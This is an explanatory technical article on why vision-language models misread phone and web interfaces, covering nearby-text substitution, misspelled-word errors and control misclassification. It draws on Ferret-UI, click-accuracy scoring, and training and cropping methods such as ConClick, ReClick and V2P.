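# How vision-language models misread user interfaces: nearby text, misspelled words and misclassified controls

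## How a model reads a screen and how its errors are counted

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers increasingly use such models to operate phones, websites and desktop software. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, then writes an answer or the coordinates of a place to click. Some mistakes recur across models. They report or click text next to the target, read misspelled or made-up words as real ones, or misidentify a control's type or whether it is switched on. Researchers at Apple described the first two mistakes, and models confusing one type of control with another, in an April 2024 paper on a model called Ferret-UI.

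An imaginary travel app called Flite shows its settings on a phone screen of 828 × 1792 pixels. The app's name is at the top. The label "Price alerts" is below it, with a switch that is on, and "Trip alerts" is directly under that, with a switch that is off. A wide button further down contains a beach photo, a star icon and the words "Go Premium". Below that is a greyed-out "Save" button, and a row of tabs (Search, Trips and Account) runs along the bottom. Each item is an element, the elements a user can operate are controls, and the element or region that a question is about is the target.

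Nearby-text substitution means reporting or selecting text next to the target instead of the target itself, such as "Trip alerts" for "Price alerts". A valid-word error means reporting a real word where the screen shows a misspelled or invented one, such as "Flight" for "Flite". Attribute misclassification means giving an element the wrong type or state, such as calling the premium button a picture or reporting that the trip switch is on when it is off. In all three cases, the target exists and the model gets it wrong. Describing a "Delete account" button on this screen would be a different error, because the model would be inventing an element.

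### From screenshot to answer

The first step is resizing, which loses detail. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) notes that high-resolution screenshots are usually shrunk because of memory limits. This leaves the model fewer pieces of image to work with. Anthropic's published limits for its Claude models are 1,568 pixels per side on the standard tier and 2,576 on the high-resolution tier. The Flite screenshot fits the high-resolution limit without resizing. On the standard tier it shrinks to about 725 × 1,568, and the calling software must then scale any coordinates back up. If a developer forgets this, a click meant for the centre of the price switch, at (745, 420), lands off the switch, at about (652, 367). In a log of clicks, that would look like a perception error, although the model had read the screen correctly.

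Larger images lose more detail when resized. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, resizing reduces a 6,000 × 6,000 image from 35,344 patches (188 per side) to 2,500 (50 per side). OpenAI advises using the smaller version only when a task needs neither the original resolution nor precise coordinates, and Google's *Media resolution* page recommends the highest setting for computer use.

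Next the model cuts the image into patches and encodes them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical current design. A vision encoder converts the patches into lists of numbers called features, a small network called the merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token, and a large language model processes the tokens. Each patch measures 16 × 16 pixels, so one token covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token count as height × width / (16 × 16 × 4), or 784 tokens for an 896 × 896 image. The Flite screenshot, with its dimensions rounded to multiples of 32, becomes 1,456 tokens. If "Price alerts" fills a box 240 pixels wide and 40 high, around sixteen tokens cover it.

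Models differ in how they handle large or elongated images. The Qwen series moved to dynamic resolution, where the number of tokens changes in small steps with the image size. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) contrasts this with the tiling used by the InternVL models, where the number changes by a whole tile's worth of tokens at a time.

The language model receives the visual tokens along with the words of the instruction and writes its output piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. It writes coordinates as text in the same way. Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 whatever the size of the screen, and other software converts the coordinates into pixels. *CutVerse* (2026) describes a conversion that multiplies x by the screen's width and y by its height, divides each result by 999 and rounds down. On the Flite screen, this turns an output of (900, 234) into a click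 at (745, 419), inside the price switch.

Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) only finds lines of text and returns the characters of each line with a box around them, often with a confidence score. On the Flite screen it would return "Price alerts" and "Trip alerts", but nothing about either switch. OCR can also misread letters, but it takes no instruction about which item to read, so it can't select a neighbouring item by mistake.

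An agent can also use the accessibility tree instead of the pixels. This is the software's own list of its elements, and it exists mainly for screen readers. An entry might give the type "tab button", the state "selected" and the label "Profile". If the entry is right, the agent doesn't have to work out the label or state from the image. But developers often leave entries out. For *Screen Recognition*, Zhang, de Greef and colleagues (2021) had workers mark every visible element on 77,637 screens from 4,068 iPhone apps. On 59% of the screens, a screen reader could not reach at least one marked element, and 4% of screens exposed no elements at all. Li and Li (2022), in *Spotlight*, cite an earlier finding that 37.4% of view hierarchies, a related structure on Android, contained objects with invalid boxes. This is partly why they built a model that works from the screenshot alone. These problems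 explain why so much research went into reading pixels, though the figures are several years old and today's apps may do better.

### Referring, grounding and the scoring rules

Researchers test screen reading with two kinds of task. In a referring task, the model gets a region of the screen and must identify what is there, as in "What is the text in this box?" In a grounding task, it gets a description and must locate the matching element, as in "Find the switch for price alerts." Nearby-text substitution can occur in either task. Valid-word errors are easiest to see in referring tasks, because the model has to write the word out.

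Transcribed text is usually scored by exact match, which requires the answer to equal the label character for character. An answer of "Trip alerts" for the label "Price alerts" scores zero, as do "Flight" for "Flite" and "Price alert" for "Price alerts". A falling exact-match score therefore shows that a model is reading less accurately, but not whether it read text from the wrong place or changed the spelling.

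When the answer is a box, the common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. A prediction usually counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. Suppose the label box for "Price alerts" is 240 pixels wide and runs from 400 to 440 pixels down the screen, and a model draws a box of the same size 15 pixels too low. The shared area is 240 × 25 = 6,000 square pixels and the total is 13,200, so the IoU is 0.45 and the prediction fails. A box around "Trip alerts" has an IoU of zero and also fails, so a slightly misplaced box and a wrong element count as the same error. The threshold can also be too lenient. A box that starts in the right place but runs down to 470 pixels, into the top of "Trip alerts", has an IoU of 0.57 and passes.

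Click accuracy measures only whether the predicted point falls inside the labelled box. The box that was 15 pixels too low counts as a hit because its centre is still on the label. Zhang and colleagues scored their element detector both ways. Its mean average precision, which combines how many elements a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, was 71.3% under the IoU rule and 75.4% when only the centre had to fall inside the labelled box. For page controls, the small rows of dots under a carousel, it rose from 65.4% to 87.3%. For selected checkboxes it stayed at 27.4%, because the detector's main error was getting the element's type wrong, which a looser position rule does not correct.

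Click accuracy also leaves out some information. When the target is the price switch, a click on blank space and a click on the trip switch both count as misses, though only the second changes a setting. A hit doesn't show whether the model read the switch as on or off, which determines whether it should click at all.

### Ferret-UI and what its scores measure

The three-part description comes from *Ferret-UI* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper adapts Ferret, a model for referring and grounding in ordinary photographs, to phone screens, which are longer than most photographs and full of small items. Many of its questions concern icons covering less than 0.1% of the screen. The basic version of the model encodes the whole screen as one reduced image. A second version, called "anyres", also splits the screen into two halves and encodes each separately, which enlarges small details.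 The resolution was still modest by current standards. *Ferret-UI 2* (Li, You and colleagues, 2024) gives it as 336 × 672 pixels, or 672 × 336 for landscape screens. At that size, an icon covering 0.1% of the Flite screen is about 15 pixels across, roughly the width of one of the encoder's patches.

The training data included 84,685 iPhone screens and 26,527 Android screens. For each platform, You and colleagues defined seven elementary tasks. The three referring tasks were reading text, recognising icons and classifying "widgets" (their word for elements). The four grounding tasks were finding a given text, icon or widget, and listing everything on the screen. They left the listing task out of the averages. Text had to match exactly, icon and widget types had to be right, and boxes had to pass the 0.5 IoU rule. Each elementary task had 5,000 test samples, or as many as their procedure generated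 if that was fewer. They compared their model with GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images.

| Average score (%) | iPhone referring | Android referring | iPhone grounding | Android grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret, before interface training | 13.3 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| Ferret-UI, whole screen only | 80.5 | 82.4 | 79.4 | 83.5 |
| Ferret-UI with enlarged sub-images | 82.4 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
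| GPT-4V | 61.3 | 37.7 | 70.3 | 4.7 |

Training on interfaces accounts for nearly all of the gain over Ferret. The enlarged sub-images add about two points on iPhone screens and almost nothing on Android. With 5,000 samples, chance can move a single task's score by about one point either way, so the iPhone gain is probably real, but the Android gain may be due to chance.

The GPT-4V row needs more caution. Keen You and colleagues ran it on a random 100 instances to save money, and with 100 samples a single task's score can be off by ten points in either direction. GPT-4V also could not supply coordinates, so for grounding they drew numbered boxes on the screenshot and had it pick one. That is an easier task in principle, which may explain why GPT-4V scored highest at finding text on iPhones. On crowded Android screens the number labels could cover the elements they marked, so the 4.7 reflects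 the marking method as well as the model.

A more basic limit is that no person wrote the correct answers for the elementary tasks. The detector from *Screen Recognition* supplied the boxes and types, and Apple's OCR software supplied the text. The scores therefore measure agreement with those two systems. *Ferret-UI* shows a case of partly cut-off text that the model read correctly but the OCR software got wrong, which exact match counts as the model's error. Conversely, if the OCR software turned "Flite" into "Flight", a model that made the same mistake would gain a point, and one that read the word correctly would lose it.

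Choices in preparing the data further limit what the scores measure. You et al. merged "checked" and "unchecked" into one class for both checkboxes and toggles, so their classification scores don't measure whether a model can tell on from off. For the tasks that involve finding an element, they dropped elements that occur more than once on a screen. This makes the right answer unambiguous, but it also removes some of the cases where a model is most likely to pick the wrong one of two similar elements.

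The other limit, which matters most for the three errors, is that You et al. never count how often each one occurs. They present the errors through example screenshots and remark that a mistake is "common" or that the model has a "tendency". An average of 82.4% leaves 17.6% of answers wrong, but they don't report how many of those involve neighbouring text, altered words, loose boxes or faulty labels.

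### What the later Ferret-UI models report

Ferret-UI 2 improved the labels. People drew the boxes for iPhone, iPad and Apple TV screens, though OCR still supplied the text. The boxes for web pages came from the pages' own code. Averaged over five platforms, the version with the same language model as the original Ferret-UI scored 81.3% on both referring and grounding, against the original's 64.2% and 57.2%. Li and colleagues also report scores by task for a version with a different language model. Its scores ranged from 69.3% on iPads to 80.5% on web pages for reading text, and from 78.7% to 83.6% for classifying widgets. They do not sort the wrong answers by kind.

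GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V, scored 56.5% on referring when the researchers gave it no visual mark for the region, and 87.9% when they drew a red rectangle around the target. The second score is higher than that of any version of Ferret-UI 2. Much of what looked like poor reading was apparently trouble identifying which part of the screen the question referred to, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

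*Ferret-UI Lite* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes the most recent model in the line, a small one meant to run on the device itself. The paper reports scores for grounding and multi-step navigation, but no longer for transcribing text or classifying controls. The model's click accuracy was 91.6% on ScreenSpot-V2, a test set of phone, web and desktop screens, and 53.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution professional software. On a third set, OSWorld-G, the abstract gives 61.2% and the detailed tables give 55.3%.

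The OSWorld-G results include a category called refusal, where the right response is to decline because nothing on the screen fits the instruction. Ferret-UI Lite scored 0.0% there, as did 13 of the 18 other systems in the comparison, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 38.9%. A model trained to answer every instruction with a point will produce one even when there is no target, so these zeros probably reflect training as much as perception. They belong with the invented "Delete account" button, and adding them to a count of nearby-text substitutions would inflate it. Yang and colleagues don't break down the wrong clicks made when the target does exist.

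## Reading the neighbouring text instead of the target

In a referring task, a model makes a nearby-text substitution when it writes out the text beside the box specified in the question instead of the text inside it. On the Flite screen, the model answers "Trip alerts" when the box is around "Price alerts". The answer is spelled correctly and appears on the screen, so someone who sees only the answer has little reason to doubt it.

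Other mistakes also produce a wrong label in this test. If the model answers "Price alerts Trip alerts", it has read too large an area. If it answers "Price alarms", it has read the right place but changed a word. If it answers "Flight deals", which appears nowhere on the screen, it has invented the label. Sometimes the calling software causes the error. In *Q-Mask*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to reorder their coordinates for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which takes the vertical coordinate first. Software that skips this step points the model at a different part of the screen, so the model will appear to have swapped one label for another even if it reads that part perfectly. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the text of the surrounding elements as well as the correct answer.

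### Early evidence

In an early study, *Widget Captioning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write short descriptions of unlabelled Android controls, so that screen readers could announce them. The model was simpler than current vision-language models. They examined 50 low-scoring captions and attributed 21 of them to confusion with nearby elements. On one sign-up screen, for example, the model wrote "enter phone number" for a field whose reference caption was "write street address". Another 10 errors involved elements that looked alike, and 9 captions were too generic. The last 10 were correct but worded differently from the reference, such as "close" for "exit".

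That makes 21 of 40 real errors, but the sample included only captions that shared no words with any reference. It would have excluded "enter phone number" for "enter street address", because both contain "enter". The share among all errors could be higher or lower.

The model's only image input was a 64 × 64 greyscale crop of the target element. It received the wording of other elements as text from the view hierarchy, so blurred pixels can't explain how a neighbour's words ended up in a caption. The model had the correct text for the neighbour but applied it to the target. Even so, the hierarchy improved the captions overall, with human raters endorsing 78.6% of the full model's captions, against 62.4% for a version that had only the crop.

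In *Ferret-UI*, You et al. found the same confusion when their model read text. It often reported neighbouring text when the target was small or very close to other text. They report that adding enlarged sub-images made these errors less frequent, and they show an example that the basic version got wrong and the version with sub-images got right. They saw related errors when the model had to find a text or classify a small icon.

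Without counts, we can only estimate the size of this improvement from the average score. Sub-images raised the average across three referring tasks, including text reading, by 1.9 points on iPhones. If the whole gain came from text reading, that task improved by 5.7 points. On Android, the average did not change. This weakens the case for lost detail as the explanation, because You and colleagues describe Android screens as having more and smaller elements, which enlargement should help most.

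### What shrinking does to two lines of text

*Ferret-UI* attributes the error to shrinking the whole screen, which destroys small visual details. The encoder's image and patch sizes show how this could mix up two labels. Ferret-UI inherited its design from Ferret, which uses CLIP-ViT-L/14@336p as its image encoder (Haoxuan You, Zhang and colleagues, *Ferret*, 2023). The encoder takes an image of 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14. *Ferret-v2* (2024) gives the same resolution for the original Ferret.

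One of the screen sizes in the Ferret-UI data is an iPhone screen of 1125 × 2436 pixels. The encoder divides its input into a 24 × 24 grid of patches. If the software squeezes the whole screen into the square input, each patch covers about 47 original pixels across (1125 / 24) and 102 down (2436 / 24). In a list with letters 30 pixels tall and a new line every 50 pixels, two lines would share each row of patches, and the letters would shrink to about four pixels tall. Padding the screen to a square instead of squeezing it would not change these vertical figures.

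In the sub-image version, each half of the screen gets 336 × 336 pixels of its own. A half is 1218 pixels tall, so a patch now covers about 51 pixels vertically.

| | Whole screen | Half screen |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels per patch (width × height) | 47 × 102 | 47 × 51 |
| Lines of text per row of patches | about 2 | about 1 |
| Height of a 30-pixel letter after resizing | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |

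Splitting the screen in half also nearly restores the letters' shape. Squeezing the whole screen compresses its height more than twice as much as its width, while squeezing a half-screen compresses both almost equally.

Two lines that share a patch are harder to separate, though not impossible, since one patch's features can carry information about both. Sharing a patch also affects how the model receives the box, which Ferret represents in two ways. It writes the corners as coordinates on a scale of 1,000 steps, which is fine enough here, at about 2.4 pixels per vertical step. It also samples 512 points inside the box and computes each point's features by blending those of the surrounding patches. In the whole-screen version, the centres of those patches are about 102 pixels apart vertically, so a point inside one line of the list can pick up features from several lines, even when the box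 is drawn perfectly.

### Zooming out and shrinking the font

If lost detail causes these errors, smaller text should also cause trouble for newer models. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *GUI-Perturbed*, although they measured clicks instead of reading. They took 390 steps from archived web pages and rendered each page in four ways: unchanged, restyled, at 70% zoom, and with smaller fonts. They tested Qwen2.5-VL and two models other developers had built on it, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1, each with about 7 billion parameters. Some instructions named the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), while others gave its position relative to something else ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). They tested each model on both kinds of instruction, with and without written reasoning, which gives twelve comparisons for each change to the pages.

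Zooming out lowered click accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 points, depending on the model and the type of instruction. Nine of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. Across all twelve, 485 clicks went from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right. With smaller fonts, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 2.8, and none of the twelve comparisons was significant.

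The font change was too mild to show that text size hardly matters and that something else about zooming causes the harm. The software multiplied each font size by 0.8 but never went below 11 pixels. Text of 16 pixels shrank to 12.8, text of 12 pixels shrank only to 11, and by the same formula text of 10 pixels would have grown to 11. At 70% zoom, those three sizes become 11.2, 8.4 and 7. The smallest text, which should cause the most trouble, therefore changed least. The layout also stayed in place, so the shrunken words probably had more space around them, whereas You and colleagues found the error in text packed closely together.

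The test could also have missed a modest effect. Smaller fonts changed the outcome of about 11% of the clicks, or around 42 of the 390 in each comparison. At that rate, accuracy would need a net fall of roughly 3.5 percentage points for a single comparison to reach significance.

Zooming has the opposite problem, because it changes too much at once. It shrinks the text and moves everything on the page. It also cuts each target to about half its area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. Wang and colleagues think the movement best explains the extra misses, because they saw models clicking where the target had been at the original scale and concluded that the models had memorised positions. They don't report how often this happened, or how many of the extra misses landed on neighbouring text.

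The result does support the narrower claim that making a page smaller hurt these models' performance. They accept images of up to 12.8 million pixels, several times the size of an ordinary browser window, so the severe shrinking in the Ferret-UI example probably didn't occur here. The cause could be lost detail, smaller targets or displaced elements.

### Seeing the text or finding the region

A model may return the neighbour's text because it can't make out the target's letters and falls back on something more legible, or because it reads every line well but can't work out which one the box refers to. If the neighbour is set in the same type as the target and the model spells it correctly, the target was probably legible too, which suggests the second cause.

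In the *Ferret-UI 2* tests described earlier, GPT-4o's score on referring tasks rose sharply when a red rectangle marked the target, which supports this second explanation. The rectangle made the region easier to find but added no detail to the text inside it. However, the score also covers icons and control types, so the gain for text alone may differ.

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) separates the two abilities more directly, using letters instead of labels. The researchers drew a red oval around one letter of a string and asked which letter it was. All four of their main models could spell out the whole string with the oval in place, but named the circled letter correctly only about 79% of the time on average. When they were wrong, they often gave the letter next to it. The models could also spell the one string of the three that was a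 random sequence of letters, so familiarity with the word does not explain the spelling.

Putting three spaces between the letters raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-4o's by 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95%, and only 12 of its 40 remaining errors were adjacent letters. Crowding can therefore make a model report a neighbouring letter even when the text is legible. Of two open models with identical image encoders, the one with the larger language model did much better, which suggests that part of the difficulty arises after the encoder. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues showed that encoders retained enough information for two of their other tasks, but did not check this for the circled letters.

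The original Ferret already confused objects with their neighbours in ordinary photographs. Haoxuan You and colleagues gave it a box around an object and two possible names, one of which belonged to a different kind of object nearby. Ferret's 7-billion-parameter version scored 79.4%, so it chose the neighbour about one time in five. LLaVA, a general model of that period, scored 50.3%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. The task involved no reading, although some of the objects may have been small.

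In *GUI-Perturbed*, the type of instruction affected accuracy far more than the zoom did. On unchanged pages, the three models clicked correctly 87% to 93% of the time when the instruction named the target. When it gave the target's position relative to another element, accuracy fell to between 35% and 66%, although the target was equally visible in the same screenshots. This task is harder than reading from a box because the model must first find the other element, but the result shows that models can find legible text and still handle its position poorly.

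### Region reading in newer models

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model could read the text in a given box and give the box for a given text. They asked 2,725 questions of each kind about the same set of more than 970 images, mostly street scenes, receipts and documents. They scored reading by exact match, after tidying spaces and some punctuation, and locating by F1, which penalises both missed boxes and extra ones.

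| Model | Reading the text in a given box (%) | Finding a given text (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 61.1 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 25.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 10.6 | 0.6 |

The clearest evidence comes from Gemini, which found named text in images fairly well but could report the text in a given box only about a quarter of the time. Finding named text requires recognising it, so illegible letters alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, even though the two scores use different measures and recognising a known phrase is easier than transcribing an unknown one.

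GPT 5.2's low scores are probably due more to trouble with coordinates than to trouble with reading. It answered 91.7% of questions correctly on DocVQA, a test about the contents of documents, but almost never placed a box correctly. It may therefore be unable to locate the place that the coordinates in a question refer to. Newer versions of several of these models are now available and may do better.

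Some of the wrong answers Xu and colleagues report seem to come from text elsewhere in the image. Asked about a box containing "vitaminwater", GPT 5.2 answered "Unicorn Power!" and a small Qwen model answered "HERO". On what appears to be a water bill, GPT 5.2 gave the name of the water company when the box contained the heading for the billing month. Xu and colleagues chose these examples to show their own model succeeding where others failed, and they don't count errors of this kind, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

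If models struggle to connect a box with the text inside it, training them to do so should help even without a sharper image. In *GutenOCR*, Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues (2026) retrained two Qwen2.5-VL models on millions of document pages, each given as a single uncropped image, with tasks that included reading only the text inside a given box. On 10,500 held-out pages, a combined score for reading and locating text rose from 0.40 to 0.82 for the larger model, and reading from a given region improved substantially. Some of the gain must come from practice with similar documents. But on another test, Fox, the models became better at reading regions and worse at some other tasks, including reading text marked by a coloured box. A general improvement in recognising letters would not produce this mix of gains and losses.

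More training does not always help. Wang and colleagues retrained UI-TARS-1.5 on up to about 25,000 examples, in some cases including zoomed and shrunken pages, but zooming out still lowered its score by 5 to 6 points. However, they adjusted only 0.042% of its parameters, a much lighter retraining than in *GutenOCR*.

Xu and colleagues instead trained their Q-Mask model to mark the relevant region, using only the image and the question, before answering. The 3-billion-parameter version read 50.6% of boxes correctly, more than Gemini 3.0 Pro but less than the large Qwen models. They compared the model with and without the marking component on general questions about images and documents, where marking mostly helped. They did not make this comparison for reading from a box, so it is unknown how much marking reduces neighbour errors.

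Vision-language models may make this error because they read partly by copying text from a chosen place. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that the attention heads that Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL use for transcription overlap with those they use for retrieving and copying information. Attention heads are the components that pass information from one part of the input to another. If reading works this way, a model that chose the wrong place would copy the neighbouring label accurately. The study did not test this error.

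### Cropping and marking the target

The simplest workaround is to crop the screenshot to the target before asking, so that the model has no neighbouring text to substitute. But if accuracy improves, it is still unclear which fault the crop fixed. *Clipstral* (2026), which tests how well models match images to captions, points out that its crops both preserve the original pixel density and make the detail easier to locate. Cropping also removes context that can help with an ambiguous word. The region-reading task in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, keeps the whole image for context and instructs the model to transcribe only the text inside a given box.

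A cleaner experiment would test the two changes separately on the same screens, first marking the target without enlarging it, then enlarging an area that still includes its neighbours. The red rectangle in the *Ferret-UI 2* tests resembles the first change, and Ferret-UI's sub-images resemble the second. Both helped, but on different models. For a model that reduces a phone screen to 336 × 336 pixels, lost detail is a plausible cause of many substitutions. For newer models that take in screens at or near full size, the evidence suggests that the cause is more likely to be trouble connecting the box with the right text.

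## Clicking an element that resembles the target

When developers at Apple tested how well Ferret-UI could find a given text on a screen, the model sometimes drew its box around text beside the target, a confusion also seen in the reading tests. In other cases it drew the box too loosely around the right text, or the same text appeared in several places and it chose a copy that the test didn't accept. The model can hardly be blamed for choosing the wrong copy, since the instruction doesn't specify which one to choose. The developers had tried to keep repeated elements out of the test, so the software that supplied the labels may have missed or misread a copy. They suggest letting a model answer with several boxes when several fit.

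Most later research measures clicks instead of boxes, and click accuracy doesn't distinguish between four kinds of mistake. On the Flite screen, a model asked to turn off price alerts could click the blank space beside the switch, or the trip switch below it. If told to turn on trip alerts, it could click the "Trips" tab at the bottom of the screen, a distant look-alike. If told to click the switch to the right of "Price alerts", it could click those words, which the instruction mentions only to locate the switch. Clicking blank space is an aiming error, but in the other three cases the model chooses the wrong element, which better aim won't fix.

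### Where wrong clicks land

The largest count of wrong clicks comes from *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It tested ten open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G, MMBench-GUI L2, UI-Vision and 5,000 examples held back from a training set called Click100K, which gave 161,640 predictions. It left out OSWorld-G's refusal examples, so every example had a target. A separate program, OmniParser, marked the elements on each screenshot. *ConClick* counted a miss as a wrong-element click if it landed inside a marked element, and as a background click otherwise.

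Averaged over the models, about 74% to 88% of missed clicks landed on another element, depending on the dataset. For individual models on individual datasets, the share ranged from 64% to 95%. Crowded screens don't explain this, because the median chance of a uniformly random click hitting a non-target element on the same failed examples was only 23% to 39% across the five datasets.

A model could beat random clicking just by having learned to click on controls, even if it chose among them at random. Agreement between models is more informative. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more clicked the same distractor (a wrong element that a model is liable to choose). In 13% to 28% of the examples that at least five got wrong, five or more clicked the same one. Models choosing at random on a crowded screen would rarely agree like this, so something about those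 elements attracts the clicks.

There are two reasons to discount the agreement somewhat. The ten models are not independent, because UI-TARS-1.5, GTA1 and V2P all derive from Qwen2.5-VL and may share its weaknesses. Several models could also agree because they are right and the label is wrong. Ruotian Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash check 500 wrong-element clicks, and it judged that only the labelled target fitted the instruction in 94% of them. The other 6% probably cluster in the examples where models agree. Two people also reviewed 100 supposed misses and confirmed 92.

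Higher click accuracy doesn't always mean fewer clicks on the wrong element. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5 (54.8% against 49.7%), but it also clicked wrong elements more often (38.2% of all predictions against 33.0%). UI-TARS-1.5 missed the target more often, but more of its misses fell outside any element.

### More errors far away, but denser close by

The *ConClick* study also sorted misses by distance. It drew a rectangle around each target, three times the target's width and height, and called everything inside near and everything outside far. For every model on every dataset, the largest group of errors was clicks on far elements, but errors were denser near the target.

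Most wrong clicks can land far from the target even when they are denser near it, because the near region is small. Suppose the "Save" button on the Flite screen is 200 pixels wide and 80 high. Its near region measures 600 × 240 pixels, which is 144,000 of the screen's 1,483,776 pixels, or 9.7%. If 30 of 100 wrong clicks land inside the region and 70 outside, the region gets about 3.1 wrong clicks for each 1% of the screen's area, about four times the 0.8 that the rest of the screen gets.

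The contrast grows as targets shrink. If a target covers 0.1% of the screen, its near region covers 0.9%. If one wrong click in ten landed there, the density of wrong clicks would be about twelve times that in the rest of the screen. Ruotian Zhang and colleagues computed this ratio for regions from two to five times the target's width and height. The lowest value across all 200 combinations of model, dataset and region size was 2.7.

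"Far" can be misleading here because the near region scales with the target. The label "Price alerts" is 40 pixels high, so its near region ends 40 pixels below it. A click on the lower part of "Trip alerts", the next line, could therefore count as far. In a toolbar of tiny icons, an icon two places from the target also counts as far. The large far-element group thus mixes distant look-alikes with elements that a person would call neighbours.

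In the near-element group, by contrast, a click that is slightly off in a tightly packed menu lands on the next item, and the count doesn't distinguish it from a deliberate choice of that item. Items close together also tend to look alike, since designers put similar controls in the same row or list. The study didn't label distractors by what attracted the clicks, so we can't tell how much of the clustering near the target comes from closeness and how much from resemblance.

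### Training a model against its distractors

Ordinary click training shows the model only the correct coordinates. ConClick, the training method the paper is named after, also shows it a wrong element that other models clicked. To find these elements, Ruotian Zhang and colleagues ran GTA1 and GUI-Libra on training screenshots and kept the examples where both clicked the same wrong element. Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked that the label was right and the shared choice was wrong. This left 4,292 pairs of a target and a wrong element, and the researchers added 4,292 ordinary examples.

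The method gives every candidate region a score based on the model's attention, meaning how strongly the end of the instruction draws on each piece of the image. Training then applies two penalties on top of the usual one for wrong coordinates:

- The first compares the target with the known distractor and up to three other regions that currently score highest. It equals −log of the target's share after a softmax, which turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If all five regions score the same, the target's share is 1/5 and the penalty is 1.61.
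- The second compares the target with the known distractor alone. It equals log(1 + exp(0.3 + distractor's score − target's score)). If the distractor leads by 1, the penalty is 1.54. If the target leads by 2, it falls to 0.17.

The second penalty keeps pushing after the target has pulled ahead, because the 0.3 demands a margin and not just a win.

Retraining Qwen3-VL-8B this way raised its click accuracy from 54.7% to 66.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, from 83.7% to 86.3% on MMBench-GUI L2 and from 63.3% to 70.2% on OSWorld-G. The contrast with distractors accounts for only part of the average gain of 6.9 points. Ordinary training on the same number of random examples gained 3.4 points, switching to the harder examples, still with ordinary training, added 1.3, and the two new penalties added 2.2. Some of the first 3.4 points may not reflect better perception, because the original model answered in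 pixels, while the retrained ones used a scale of 0 to 1,000 and a different prompt. On two other models, InternVL3.5-8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the new penalties added about one point each.

ReClick, the companion method, adds a second round of clicks when the model answers, without changing the model itself. The model first clicks on the full screenshot. The software then divides the screen into four large overlapping regions, picks the two with the highest attention scores, and adds a crop centred on the first click. It doubles the size of all three crops and has the model click again in each. To choose among the four clicks, the software gives equal weight to two measures: how probable the model finds a click's coordinates given the other views, and how close the click is to the others.

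This raised accuracy by a further 6.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, 1.0 on MMBench-GUI L2 and 1.6 on OSWorld-G, but required up to four passes over the image. Most of the benefit comes from the two region crops. Without them, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell to 66.3%, almost the starting level. How the software picks those regions matters much less, because a fixed attention readout in place of the learned scores still gave 72.2%. The rule that rewards closeness also has a weakness, because if most views lead to the same distractor, their agreement counts in its favour.

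The results on ScreenSpot-Pro look different when clicks on the wrong element are counted separately from other misses, which are clicks on the background and any unusable answers.

| Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro | Target hit (%) | Wrong element (%) | Other miss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7 | 33.8 | 11.5 |
| Ordinary training, random examples | 59.9 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| ConClick | 66.0 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
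| ConClick and ReClick | 72.4 | 25.9 | 1.8 |

ConClick was designed to stop models from clicking the wrong element, but about two thirds of its gain on this test came from reducing other kinds of misses. It cut wrong-element clicks by only 3.5 points, and ReClick cut them by another 4.4. After both methods, 94% of the remaining misses landed on another element, up from 75% at the start. In contrast, three quarters of ConClick's gain on OSWorld-G came from fewer wrong-element clicks.

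### Clicks that just miss

*V2P* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a different retraining method to improve a model's aim. It started from GUI-Actor, a model that clicks wherever its attention is strongest, then penalised attention outside the target and trained the model to concentrate attention on the target's centre instead of spreading it evenly to the edges. With the same training data, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 44.6% to 52.5%. Removing the focus on the centre lowered accuracy by 5.0 points.

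Chen and colleagues also examined 182 examples that GUI-Actor got wrong and V2P got right. They attributed 50.5% of these errors to "background distraction" and 35.7% to confusion between an element's centre and its edges. Their "background" means everything outside the target, including other elements, so the 50.5% doesn't contradict *ConClick*. The sample contains only errors that V2P fixed, so these shares don't describe GUI-Actor's errors in general. Ruotian Zhang and colleagues tested both models and found that V2P was 8.2 points more accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro, but its rate of wrong-element clicks was only 2.2 points lower. V2P still failed in some cases where identical icons had different functions.

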